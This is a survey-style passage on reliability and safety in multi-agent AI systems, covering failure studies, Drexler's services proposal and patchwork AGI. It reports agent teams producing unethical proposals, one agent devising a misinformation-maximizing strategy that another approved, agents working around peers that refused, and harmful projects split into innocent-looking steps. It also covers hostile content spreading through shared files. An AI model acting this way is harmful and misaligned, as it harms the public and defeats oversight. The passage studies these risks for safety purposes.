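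Agents that work for different people must also handle conflicting requests. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that had to share resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. On food orders, preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did.

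### ScaleMAS and the loss of agents

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for one agent. They concluded that a fixed budget leaves too little for each agent once a team has more than three or four. That conclusion depends on how the agents communicate, since an agent that reads everything the others write has more to read each time the team grows.

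*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system designed to avoid this. Its agents share messages through a database instead of writing to each other directly, and they have no supervisor or assigned roles. An agent that finishes a piece of work can publish a short message and cite earlier messages it relied on. Other agents can search the database or open a particular message. Each search returns a fixed number of results, however many agents are writing.

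The search ranks messages partly by how often later messages cite them. A new message starts with a weight s of zero, and each citation changes it to

s + α(1 − s)

where α is a fixed fraction. If α is 0.2, the first citation raises the weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. The weight shrinks again over time if nobody cites the message. The system adds it to a score for how well the message's words match the search.

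With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, going from one agent to sixteen lowered the failure rate on web research from 62% to 35%. Part of this gain came from running more agents. To separate the effects, Qi and colleagues tested four agents, which succeeded 38% of the time without the database, 47% when each agent could read only its own messages, and 55% when they could read each other's. Removing the ranking by citations lowered the success rate of eight agents from 60% to 41%.

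Qi and colleagues ran up to 128 agents on two tasks. On mathematical proofs, the success rate leveled off just below 60%, and most of the gain came from the first sixteen agents. On a search for contradictions planted in software manuals, the share found rose with every doubling of the number of agents, from 4% with one agent to 51% with 128. The scoring did not penalize false reports, so this result does not show how many false alarms a larger team raises.

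ScaleMAS also tolerated missing agents well. In one test, each agent had an 80% chance of missing any given step. Eight agents still solved 22% of the proofs, down from 49% when none were absent, while a single agent solved only 2%. In another test, seven working agents found 19.4% of the contradictions with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step. No agent waits for another, and published work remains available after its author drops out.

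A system with a central coordinator lost more than half its score when agents were absent from 20% of steps. A coordinator forms a chain with the rest of the team, because no result reaches the user if the coordinator fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 29,000 runs in which researchers deliberately damaged messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for chains and teams with a hierarchy. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also finds that centralized and decentralized teams have different weak points, as the theory of computer networks predicts.

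The agents that Qi and colleagues removed went silent or returned error messages. An agent that publishes a convincing mistake is more dangerous, because other agents may cite the mistake and move it up the search results. Shared material can then cause several agents to fail together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an experiment in which hostile content placed in shared files reached 60% to 80% of the agents within eight handoffs.

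## Failures between parts: 150 incidents in deployed AI systems

A system can also fail when every part works as intended, if something goes wrong between them. Benchmarks provide little information about how often this happens in deployed products. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, looked for evidence in reports of 150 incidents involving systems that combined language models with other parts, such as document search, software tools and programs that coordinate the work.

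Of the reports, 97 came from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from companies. To qualify, an incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger a call to an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy excluded external events such as cloud outages unless the system's design made them worse. Two researchers separately coded where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. After two rounds of reconciling their differences, their agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

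| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents) | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated search index |
| Generation (writing the output) | 31 | 20.7% | Invented content after poor search results |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow service holds up the rest |
| Orchestration (coordinating the parts) | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | 16.0% | Wrong type of data |

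The last row, 16%, is the narrowest count of failures between parts. A tool that stops responding has failed on its own, so Paul and Nandy's description of all five categories as failures at the boundaries between components is too broad. The 16% is probably too low, because some retrieval failures also came from a mismatch between parts that each worked.

Monitoring each component separately missed many of the problems. In 51% of incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing every health check, because those checks measured things like speed, error messages and whether a component was running. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for teams of agents, also reports that faulty runs often finish without an error signal.

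### Nine days of wrong answers

One of the companies had a system that answered questions from a collection of documents. Such a system uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts every document in advance and stores the lists in an index. When a user asks a question, the system converts it too and retrieves the documents with the most similar lists. A language model then writes an answer from those documents.

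A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, but the part that converted questions into embeddings kept using the old one. The two models assign different numbers to the same text, so the similarity between a question and a document was no longer a reliable measure of relevance. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned its usual number of documents because it always picked the closest ones, however poor the match. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained.

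Testing each part separately would probably have missed the problem, but a check on the connection between them could have caught it. In a test system, Paul and Nandy placed a check between the search and the language model that required an average similarity of at least 0.62. The company's figure of 0.41 would have failed it. Such checks caught 73% of the silent failures that the researchers introduced on purpose. The researchers tested only one system of six components, using types of fault they already knew about, so the checks may catch a smaller share of unexpected faults.

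### How selection affects the counts

The 150 reports are not a random sample of failures. The open-source reports come mostly from systems built with two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from only a few organizations. The sample also excludes silent failures that nobody noticed. If only half of all silent failures are noticed, their true share is 68% instead of 51%, and the average time to detect them is longer than 4.2 days. On the other hand, engineers may not report crashes that they fix within minutes, which would make the share of silent failures look too high.

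The counts also can't show how likely a system is to fail, since nobody recorded how many systems were running or how many requests they handled. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend using such reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates. The incidents show how divided systems fail, but not whether they fail more often than single models, because the sample includes only incidents involving at least two AI components.

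### The missing term in the formulas

A system-level failure is a harmful outcome that occurs although every part met its own specification. Any failure of a system either involves a part that broke its specification or does not, so

P(system fails) = P(system fails and some part broke its specification) + P(system fails and no part did)

The formulas for chains, backup sets and votes cover only failures of the first kind. They start from the parts' failure rates, and the last term cannot be calculated from those rates alone.

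Suppose a chain has five parts, each of which independently breaks its specification on 1% of inputs. Suppose also that the system fails on 1% of the inputs that every part handles correctly. The chain formula gives a failure rate of 4.9%, but the actual rate is 5.9%. Making every part ten times more reliable lowers the formula's result to 0.5%, but the actual rate only to 1.5%. Two thirds of the remaining failures then happen without a faulty part. Better parts therefore increase the share of failures that happen this way, even if such failures become no more common.

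### Mars Polar Lander

NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander to this kind of failure on December 3, 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, but a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had little doubt about the cause. The board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, reconstructs the sequence of events.

Each of the lander's three legs had a ground sensor. Software read the sensors a hundred times a second and was supposed to turn off the descent engines when any one signaled touchdown twice in a row. But the legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor signal touchdown for up to about 33 milliseconds, long enough for two readings. The software stored the false touchdown and never erased it.

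About a minute later, 40 meters above the ground, the software began to allow an engine shutdown. It first checked for broken sensors by testing whether any was signaling touchdown right then. The jolt was long over, so the sensors passed. The software then acted on the stored touchdown signal and turned off the engines. John Casani, who had chaired the review board, estimated in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that the lander hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4.

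The false signal was normal behavior for the legs, and the software did what its specification required. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. But the engineers who wrote the software specification left that requirement out, so nobody tested for it.

The project had several chances to find the problem. A test of the legs in June 1997 produced the false signals, but the people who reviewed the software two weeks later did not take them into account, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. In 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' signals. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. According to JPL, a safety team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure before the landing, but the manufacturer's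 description of the software reassured the team.

### Faulty parts or missing specifications

Casani told Congress that the software was "not properly implemented". The software met its own specification but not the requirements for the whole spacecraft. An engineer can reclassify any system-level failure as a part's failure by adding the missing requirement to that part's specification afterward. In the formula, this moves the failure from the last term to the one before it and leaves the total unchanged.

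The new requirement is still useful, because it makes someone responsible for the problem and gives engineers something to test. The team that built the next lander added a line of code that erased the stored signal. But describing a past failure as a violation of a new requirement doesn't help predict the next failure. Engineers measure a part's failure rate by testing it against the specification they have, so the rate leaves out violations of requirements nobody has written down. If "specification" means a perfect list of everything the part should do, there are no system-level failures by definition, but nobody can measure the parts' failure rates.

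Some requirements also apply to parts in combination. The company with the faulty search needed its index and its question converter to use the same embedding model. Either model would have worked if both parts had used it. Because inspecting one part alone could not reveal a mismatch, someone has to be responsible for the pair.

### Leveson and Perrow on accidents

Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the 1986 experiment with separately written programs, built a theory of safety around such cases. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces chemicals without interruption while poisoning its neighbors is reliable but unsafe, while a system with unreliable parts can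 be safe if its designers make sure that no breakdown creates a hazard. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and engineers have to control it at that level.

Leveson and colleagues consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. A second copy of Mars Polar Lander's software would also have turned off the engines. They prefer to remove hazards, simplify the design or reduce the connections between parts. Leveson traces accidents to design errors, according to *safe by design* (2020), a Surfing Complexity blog post about her lectures. She could therefore accept that a specification was missing, but would look for the error in the design of the whole system instead of blaming the part.

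The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand and stop it. He thought backups can make matters worse by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks.

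Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and coupling raise the risk, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that certain industries are bound to have accidents. Perrow rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. He rated mining much lower, although it has always been dangerous. He also admitted that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

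Their main objection is that designers can choose how tightly to couple the parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Similarly, the designer of an AI system can let an agent's output take effect immediately or hold it until someone has had time to check it. However, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient, so designers usually face pressure to tighten the coupling.

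### How connections multiply

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of parts. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 10 pairs for five parts and 190 for twenty. If every pair interacts, and each interaction independently causes a failure with probability q, the interactions alone make the system fail with probability

1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2)

If one part is a hub and the others communicate only with it, there are n − 1 connections. The table shows the results when each connection causes a failure 0.1% of the time.

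| Parts | Pairs | System failure if all pairs interact | System failure with a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% | 1.9% |
| 40 | 780 | 54% | 3.8% |

These figures leave out failures of the hub, but with twenty parts the hub would have to fail almost 16% of the time before the two designs were equally risky. The hub's advantage is smaller if parts can interact without exchanging messages. Two programming agents that report only to a supervisor can still break each other's work by editing the same file. Testing every pair would also miss problems that need three parts to occur, and twenty parts form 1,140 groups of three.

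Connections also allow cascading failures, in which a problem in one part spreads to others. Paul and Nandy found cascades in 34% of their incidents. In eight of ten incidents with a tool that responded too slowly, that tool cut the whole system's capacity by 60% to 80% within minutes. The coordinating program kept each request open while it waited, which used up memory and blocked other requests. Xing and Lin (2025) point out in *Looking Forward* that cascades also cross layers of a system, as when faulty hardware or biased data leads an agent to make bad decisions.

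Most cascades begin with a part that breaks its specification, so they are not system-level failures in the strict sense. But the parts' failure rates don't show how far the damage will spread. Engineers can limit the spread with a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a failing component and returns a prepared fallback instead. In Paul and Nandy's test system, circuit breakers reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and other resources cut the share of requests affected from 78% to 28%.

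### How teams of agents fail

Agents exchange ordinary language, so a connection between them can fail in more ways than one that carries numbers. The best-known catalogue of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it by closely studying 150 execution traces, and human experts who applied the categories agreed well (kappa = 0.88). The full collection has over 1,600 traces from seven popular systems for building agent teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labeled these traces.

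MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group, system design issues, includes tasks with no clear stopping point and agents that violate their assigned role. The second, inter-agent misalignment, covers coordination failures, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting from the task. "Misalignment" here has nothing to do with ethics. The third, task verification, covers missing or incorrect checks of the results.

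The categories are easier to apply after a failure than before one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines teams of agents that made forecasts for prediction markets. In one team, which worked as a chain, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found real evidence. MAST classifies this as inadequate checking. In another team, agents who criticized each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. A third team settled on a middle value, which did not clearly match any of the 14 types.

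Finding rare types of failure also takes a lot of data. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed types, and finding 99% of them took about 2,000 runs. A collection of 150 incidents may therefore represent the main categories well but still miss rare types.

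These problems persist with newer models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had files that the others could not see. In one legal task, the lead agent said that an expert's report was "not provided". Another agent had the report, but the lead agent had never asked for it.

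No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents repeated calculations, but they accepted other agents' statements about what a document contained or whether a website was accessible. If one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others stopped trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant, unless its designers build in checks. When agents don't check each other's claims, each extra agent is another possible source of error.

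### Groups that behave worse than their members

Developers usually test how ethically a model behaves when it works alone. Two research groups have tested whether the results hold when copies of the model work together.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, on moral dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed the dilemma for six rounds. Groups were more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for single models. The shift was largest for Google's Gemma 3 and appeared in GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly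 when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

The result means that a developer who tests a single copy of a model will not learn how several copies judge the same case together. It doesn't prove that groups are less ethical, because human groups shift in the same direction and philosophers disagree about whether such sacrifices are wrong.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the behavior of a team of AI agents with that of a single agent on twelve practical tasks. Ten of the tasks involved giving business advice and were modeled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The agents in the team had jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web search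 intern, and they emailed each other to produce a joint proposal. The single agent used the same model and was given the list of roles and told to simulate a discussion among them.

Another language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using standards adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams found a smaller gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the grading model gave them 0.42 and 0.85.

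Shen and colleagues found two explanations in the agents' messages. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, concentrated on those jobs and did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that did raise concerns had little influence, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The other agents also worked around those that refused to take part, so the proposal stopped only if every agent refused. If each of five agents independently refused a harmful request 80% of the time, at least one would comply 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, so the real difference is probably smaller.

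The two remaining tasks involved writing software. In one, agents built a system that recommended news articles to maximize views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. Single agents mostly added rules to filter out suspicious articles, while teams rarely did. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy without comment.

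Across 90 variations, changing the team's size or structure had little effect on the ethics gap between single agents and teams, but changing the model had a large effect. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap on business advice shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly vanished on the software task of deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. On news recommendations, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored low as a single agent. Shen and colleagues tested no model newer than Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 still behave worse in teams.

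## Drexler's proposal to replace one general AI with many services

Although teams of agents can behave worse than their members, some researchers hope that dividing AI into parts will make it safer because each part would have less ability and power. The best-known proposal of this kind is Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was responding to a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can. In that picture, AGI is a single agent that pursues goals in the world, rewrites itself to become more intelligent and may get beyond anyone's control. Drexler argued that many limited services could together do everything such an agent could.

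Drexler had made a similar change to his proposals for nanotechnology. According to *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a blog review of the report, he first described tiny machines that copy themselves. Fears that they might multiply without limit later led him to recommend factories in which no single machine can copy itself. His AI proposal likewise allows AI to improve rapidly without any system that improves itself.

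### Bounded tasks and separate development

A service in Drexler's sense takes a request, performs a task with limited time and resources, and stops. His main example is a translation system, which receives text and returns a translation. Translating well may require deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it doesn't require planning anything beyond the translation.

Drexler expects competition to strengthen such limits. Abilities that a task doesn't need use memory and computing time, so a developer who optimizes a system for one task will tend to remove them. He compares this with vehicles, where a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. The argument works only if the task has limits. Strong optimization for an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible on the internet, would be dangerous.

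The proposal also separates building a system from using it. A translation system doesn't have to learn on the job as people do. Instead, a development process can collect data from many copies of the system, train a new version, test it and then release it. The released version doesn't change until the next release, so testers know what they are approving. Development is itself divided into separate services for designing, training, criticizing and testing systems. As AI takes over more of this work, it helps AI improve faster, though no system rewrites itself.

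In Drexler's proposal, general ability comes from being able to develop new services. If someone needs a service that doesn't exist, development services build it, and other services coordinate the results behind a single interface. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI. He expects developers to reach this generality by combining components, as they already do in self-driving cars, so nobody would have to build an all-purpose system first and then divide it.

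### The safety argument in steps

Drexler's case for safety is spread over many short chapters. It can be put as six premises and a conclusion:

1. People want AI for the services it provides, and those services consist of tasks with limited scope, time and resources.
2. Developers who optimize a system for such a task, and count the cost of computing, produce a system without abilities or goals that the task doesn't need.
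3. A separate development process can supply new and better services, so no service has to improve itself.
4. Services can together do everything a general agent could, so there is little reason to build the agent.
5. A collection of services does not have to act as a single agent with a goal of its own.
6. The worst scenarios involve a general agent that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself.
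7. AI can therefore become generally capable with much less risk of those scenarios.

Drexler concludes only that many services would be safer than one general AI. He devotes a chapter to the risks that remain, which include criminals using powerful services, addictive products, and services that interact in harmful ways. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

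### Limits on the parts and limits on the whole

Arguments for the safety of divided systems often run together three different claims:

- Each part is limited in what it can do.
- Each part is limited in what it can affect.
- The whole system is limited.

A chess program can only play chess. A general language model without tools or internet access can do many things, but it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. A part can have either of these limits without the other. Even if every part has both, the whole system may be able to do many things and affect the world directly.

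Limited abilities can add up to general ability, as they do in a computer. Each circuit in a processor performs one trivial operation, yet enough circuits can run any program. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), who favor specialized AI, concede in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that a general system's abilities rest, in theory, on a vast number of specialized operations.

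Limits on access can fail in a similar way. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but can't send email, and another can send email but can't open the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can do it together if the first is allowed to pass text to the second.

Testing each service separately leaves most combinations untested. If ten services each perform ten operations, a tester has 100 individual operations to check but a million possible sequences of three.

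Drexler's proposal requires the services together to match the abilities of a general agent. He claims that the whole won't pursue a goal of its own, because services can compete with each other and criticize each other's work. But the system as a whole can fail even if its services share no goal, and as *Institutional AI* (2026) argues, models that are safe individually can be harmful together.

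Some limits on the parts do extend to the whole system. Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. If no part has a fact, and no part can look it up or work it out from the information the others have, the whole system lacks it too. A limit on one part also limits the whole if the system can act on the world only through that part. For example, if that part is a program that can only send finished translations to a customer, the system can do nothing else, however many parts it has, although a translation can still mislead the customer.

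### Strong reasoning from small steps

Factored cognition is the idea that many small reasoning steps can combine into strong reasoning, even if the worker doing each step sees only a fragment of the problem. Christiano's plan to build a strong system from many copies of a weaker one depends on this idea. If it works, the system as a whole can do more than the limits on each worker would allow that worker to do alone.

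MAKER, which used a separate model call for each move of a puzzle, is a modest example. It completed a million moves without an error, while leading models at the time made mistakes within a few hundred. But its designers supplied the strategy, so the result is better evidence that such a system can carry out many steps accurately than that it can reason well.

Meyerson and colleagues, who built MAKER, also argue that narrow tasks make the parts safer. A model call that sees one position and returns one move has little chance to pursue a plan of its own. But its narrow view also prevents it from recognizing a harmful plan, so if someone divides a harmful project into steps that look innocent, a model that would refuse the project may carry out every step. In Shen and colleagues' business teams, agents with narrow jobs similarly did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. A system of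 narrow parts therefore needs a person or program that sees the entire task and can stop it.

### General ability spread over many agents

Limited agents could combine into a general one, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat that possibility as a danger in itself. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they call the result "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to find trends. Together they can analyze a company's finances, although none of them can do it alone.

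Drexler mostly imagines developers who assemble services deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about an unplanned patchwork, in which agents from many companies find each other and trade skills. They expect this partly because the most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore buy cheaper models that are good enough, which creates demand for specialized models and for software that assigns work to them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, make such combinations easier.

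A patchwork of agents has no release date, so developers can't test it before release as they can a single model. Its abilities could also jump if someone introduced a coordinator that was better at assigning tasks, even if none of the agents changed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for groups that keep working together.

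Their main proposal is to have agents interact in a controlled market, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. People would check important outputs before they took effect outside the market. This limits what the agents can affect as a group, which limits on individual agents cannot do. It would also make the agents much less useful, since companies want agents that can make real purchases and change real files.

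The market is one of four layers of defense, along with monitoring, regulation and safety measures for each agent. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers will be robust enough if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also suggest that agents copied from one model may cooperate more smoothly. But such copies tend to make the same errors, so a monitor built from that model could miss them.

### The critics and Drexler's answers

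Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is the most detailed early criticism of the proposal. Ngo had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, and he agreed with most of the points in a separate review by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. His central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a general agent.

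Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand an idea and another write the essay about it. He accepts that an advanced AI may have modules inside it, but expects a system that learns its own internal divisions to outperform one whose divisions people have to specify or understand.

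Drexler's report offers a partial answer. Its services are neither tiny nor all-embracing, and developers can train a whole service at once and give it broad knowledge. One large service could then understand the idea and write the essay. However, a service this broad is harder to test, which brings back Ngo's dilemma.

Ngo also expects services to merge. He argues that if many services need similar abilities, a single system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly would be more efficient. People, for example, use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Drexler could reply that services can share a component, such as one for understanding language, without becoming a single agent, and his report recommends reusing well-tested components. The services then stay separate, but a flaw in the shared component could make every service that uses it fail.

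Companies may also join services into agents to save money. In Ngo's example, a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's way of carrying it out, so the company has little reason to keep a person in charge. Ngo expects such services to merge into one system, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. By his account, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler writes in his report that human guidance is part of what makes an application useful, which gives companies a reason to keep people involved. This is persuasive while people still improve the results, but in Ngo's example they no longer do.

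The service that coordinates the others is also likely to be an agent. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, and it could use all the other services to pursue its goals. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this coordinator from bounded services too. They would then disagree, as they do about essay writing, over whether bounded services could compete with a unified system.

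The review *Drexler on AI Risk* examines how much human control might delay an AI's work. An AI told to cure cancer might choose a method that people would reject, so Drexler wants people to divide the goal into smaller ones that they can check with help from AI. The review estimates that this could delay a cure by hours or by months. It argues that most people would accept the delay, but some might be tempted to use an unrestricted agent instead. One of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis, according to the review, is his assumption that fairly responsible organizations will be well ahead of everyone else. The review expressed about 50% confidence that his approach, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

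Ngo thinks unified agents will eventually overtake services, even if services come first. Drexler concedes that someone will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. But he argues that people would by then have powerful services for designing, testing and monitoring agents. Those services would help only if they were ready in time and people used them.

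Drexler also accepts that services will routinely interact in unintended and harmful ways. He thinks developers would study these interactions and learn which designs to avoid, and that this would be easier than controlling one agent that keeps rewriting itself. Engineers can learn from frequent small failures only if they notice them, and about half of Paul and Nandy's incidents passed every health check.

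### How the forecast compares with late 2026

Drexler expected specialized services to come before any general agent. Ngo doubted much of the proposal but found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single system could do nearly everything. As of late 2026, however, the strongest systems are general models that can write, program and do advanced mathematics. They often work in teams, but usually with other general models, which are often copies of the same model with different instructions.

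This supports Ngo's argument that many tasks draw on the same abilities, as does OpenAI's plan to combine the abilities of GPT-5's two models in one. Cheap specialists still exist for narrow jobs, as Tomašev and colleagues expected, but developers did not build the best systems by combining them.

Other parts of Drexler's picture have held up better. Companies sell access to AI as a service, and they usually finish training a model before releasing a fixed version. Users mostly give models tasks that end. Drexler always distinguished broad ability from open-ended goals, and a model can have either without the other. *Drexler on AI Risk* proposed a warning sign, which was developers having to give systems broad goals to compete. An agent that works for a day on one assignment is closer to having broad goals than a translation system is, though the assignment still ends.

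The individual models that could form a patchwork have also become more capable. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that take a person a day.

In today's teams of AI agents, an agent's narrow role is usually set only by its instructions. An agent assigned to check invoices can also write software, and a persuasive message may get it to do so. A designer who wants firmer limits has to restrict the agent's access or remove abilities from the model.

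### Giving each part only the access it needs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues defend the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system receives only the access its task requires. An AI model that answers questions needs its input and a computer to run on, but not the internet, the user's files or the webcam. An attacker who takes over the model can then do only what the model had permission to do. This protection works for general models as well as narrow ones because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

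They also warn that a part with little access can be dangerous if other parts trust its output. If an email program automatically sends whatever a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread spam that infects other systems. The program therefore has to check the model's output before acting on it.

They call a system specialized if outside users can ask it for only a few, well-specified tasks, however many parts it has inside. They also argue for specialization on the grounds that larger models leak private data more easily and are more exposed to "poisoned" training data, which attackers plant to change a model's behavior. A general model also needs very varied data, which makes the planted examples harder to find.

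One argument against specialized systems comes from statistics. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more separate quantities can expect a smaller total error by combining the data than by treating each quantity alone. This favors a general system that learns from everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the result ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Their answer is strong for medical records or data that attackers can tamper with, but the success of general models suggests that the benefits of learning from broad data often outweigh these drawbacks.

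### Training abilities into removable parts

A developer can limit what a model knows by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. This requires accurate labels, which are hard to get for very large collections of text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. Using it removes more than 8% of the training data.

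Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on material about a chosen subject but controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. Normally, every training text slightly changes parameters, the numbers that the network computes with, throughout the network. With gradient routing, texts on the chosen subject mainly change a reserved group of parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which should remove the subject and leave the rest of the model intact.

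Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version and tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on the English Wikipedia. Texts labeled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for some of the other texts, so that the model learned to work without them. Biology was then harder to recover than after RMU, a standard method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology text to return to normal performance on the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment also needed 92 million.

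The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parameters specialize in biology, unlabeled biology texts also tend to change those parameters more than others, so much of what the model learns from those texts disappears too.

Isolating knowledge can reduce performance more than this. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar technique to confine a model's memory of repeated passages to reserved neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them reduced its performance further. Memorized passages consist of ordinary language, so the neurons that store them may also help the model handle other text.

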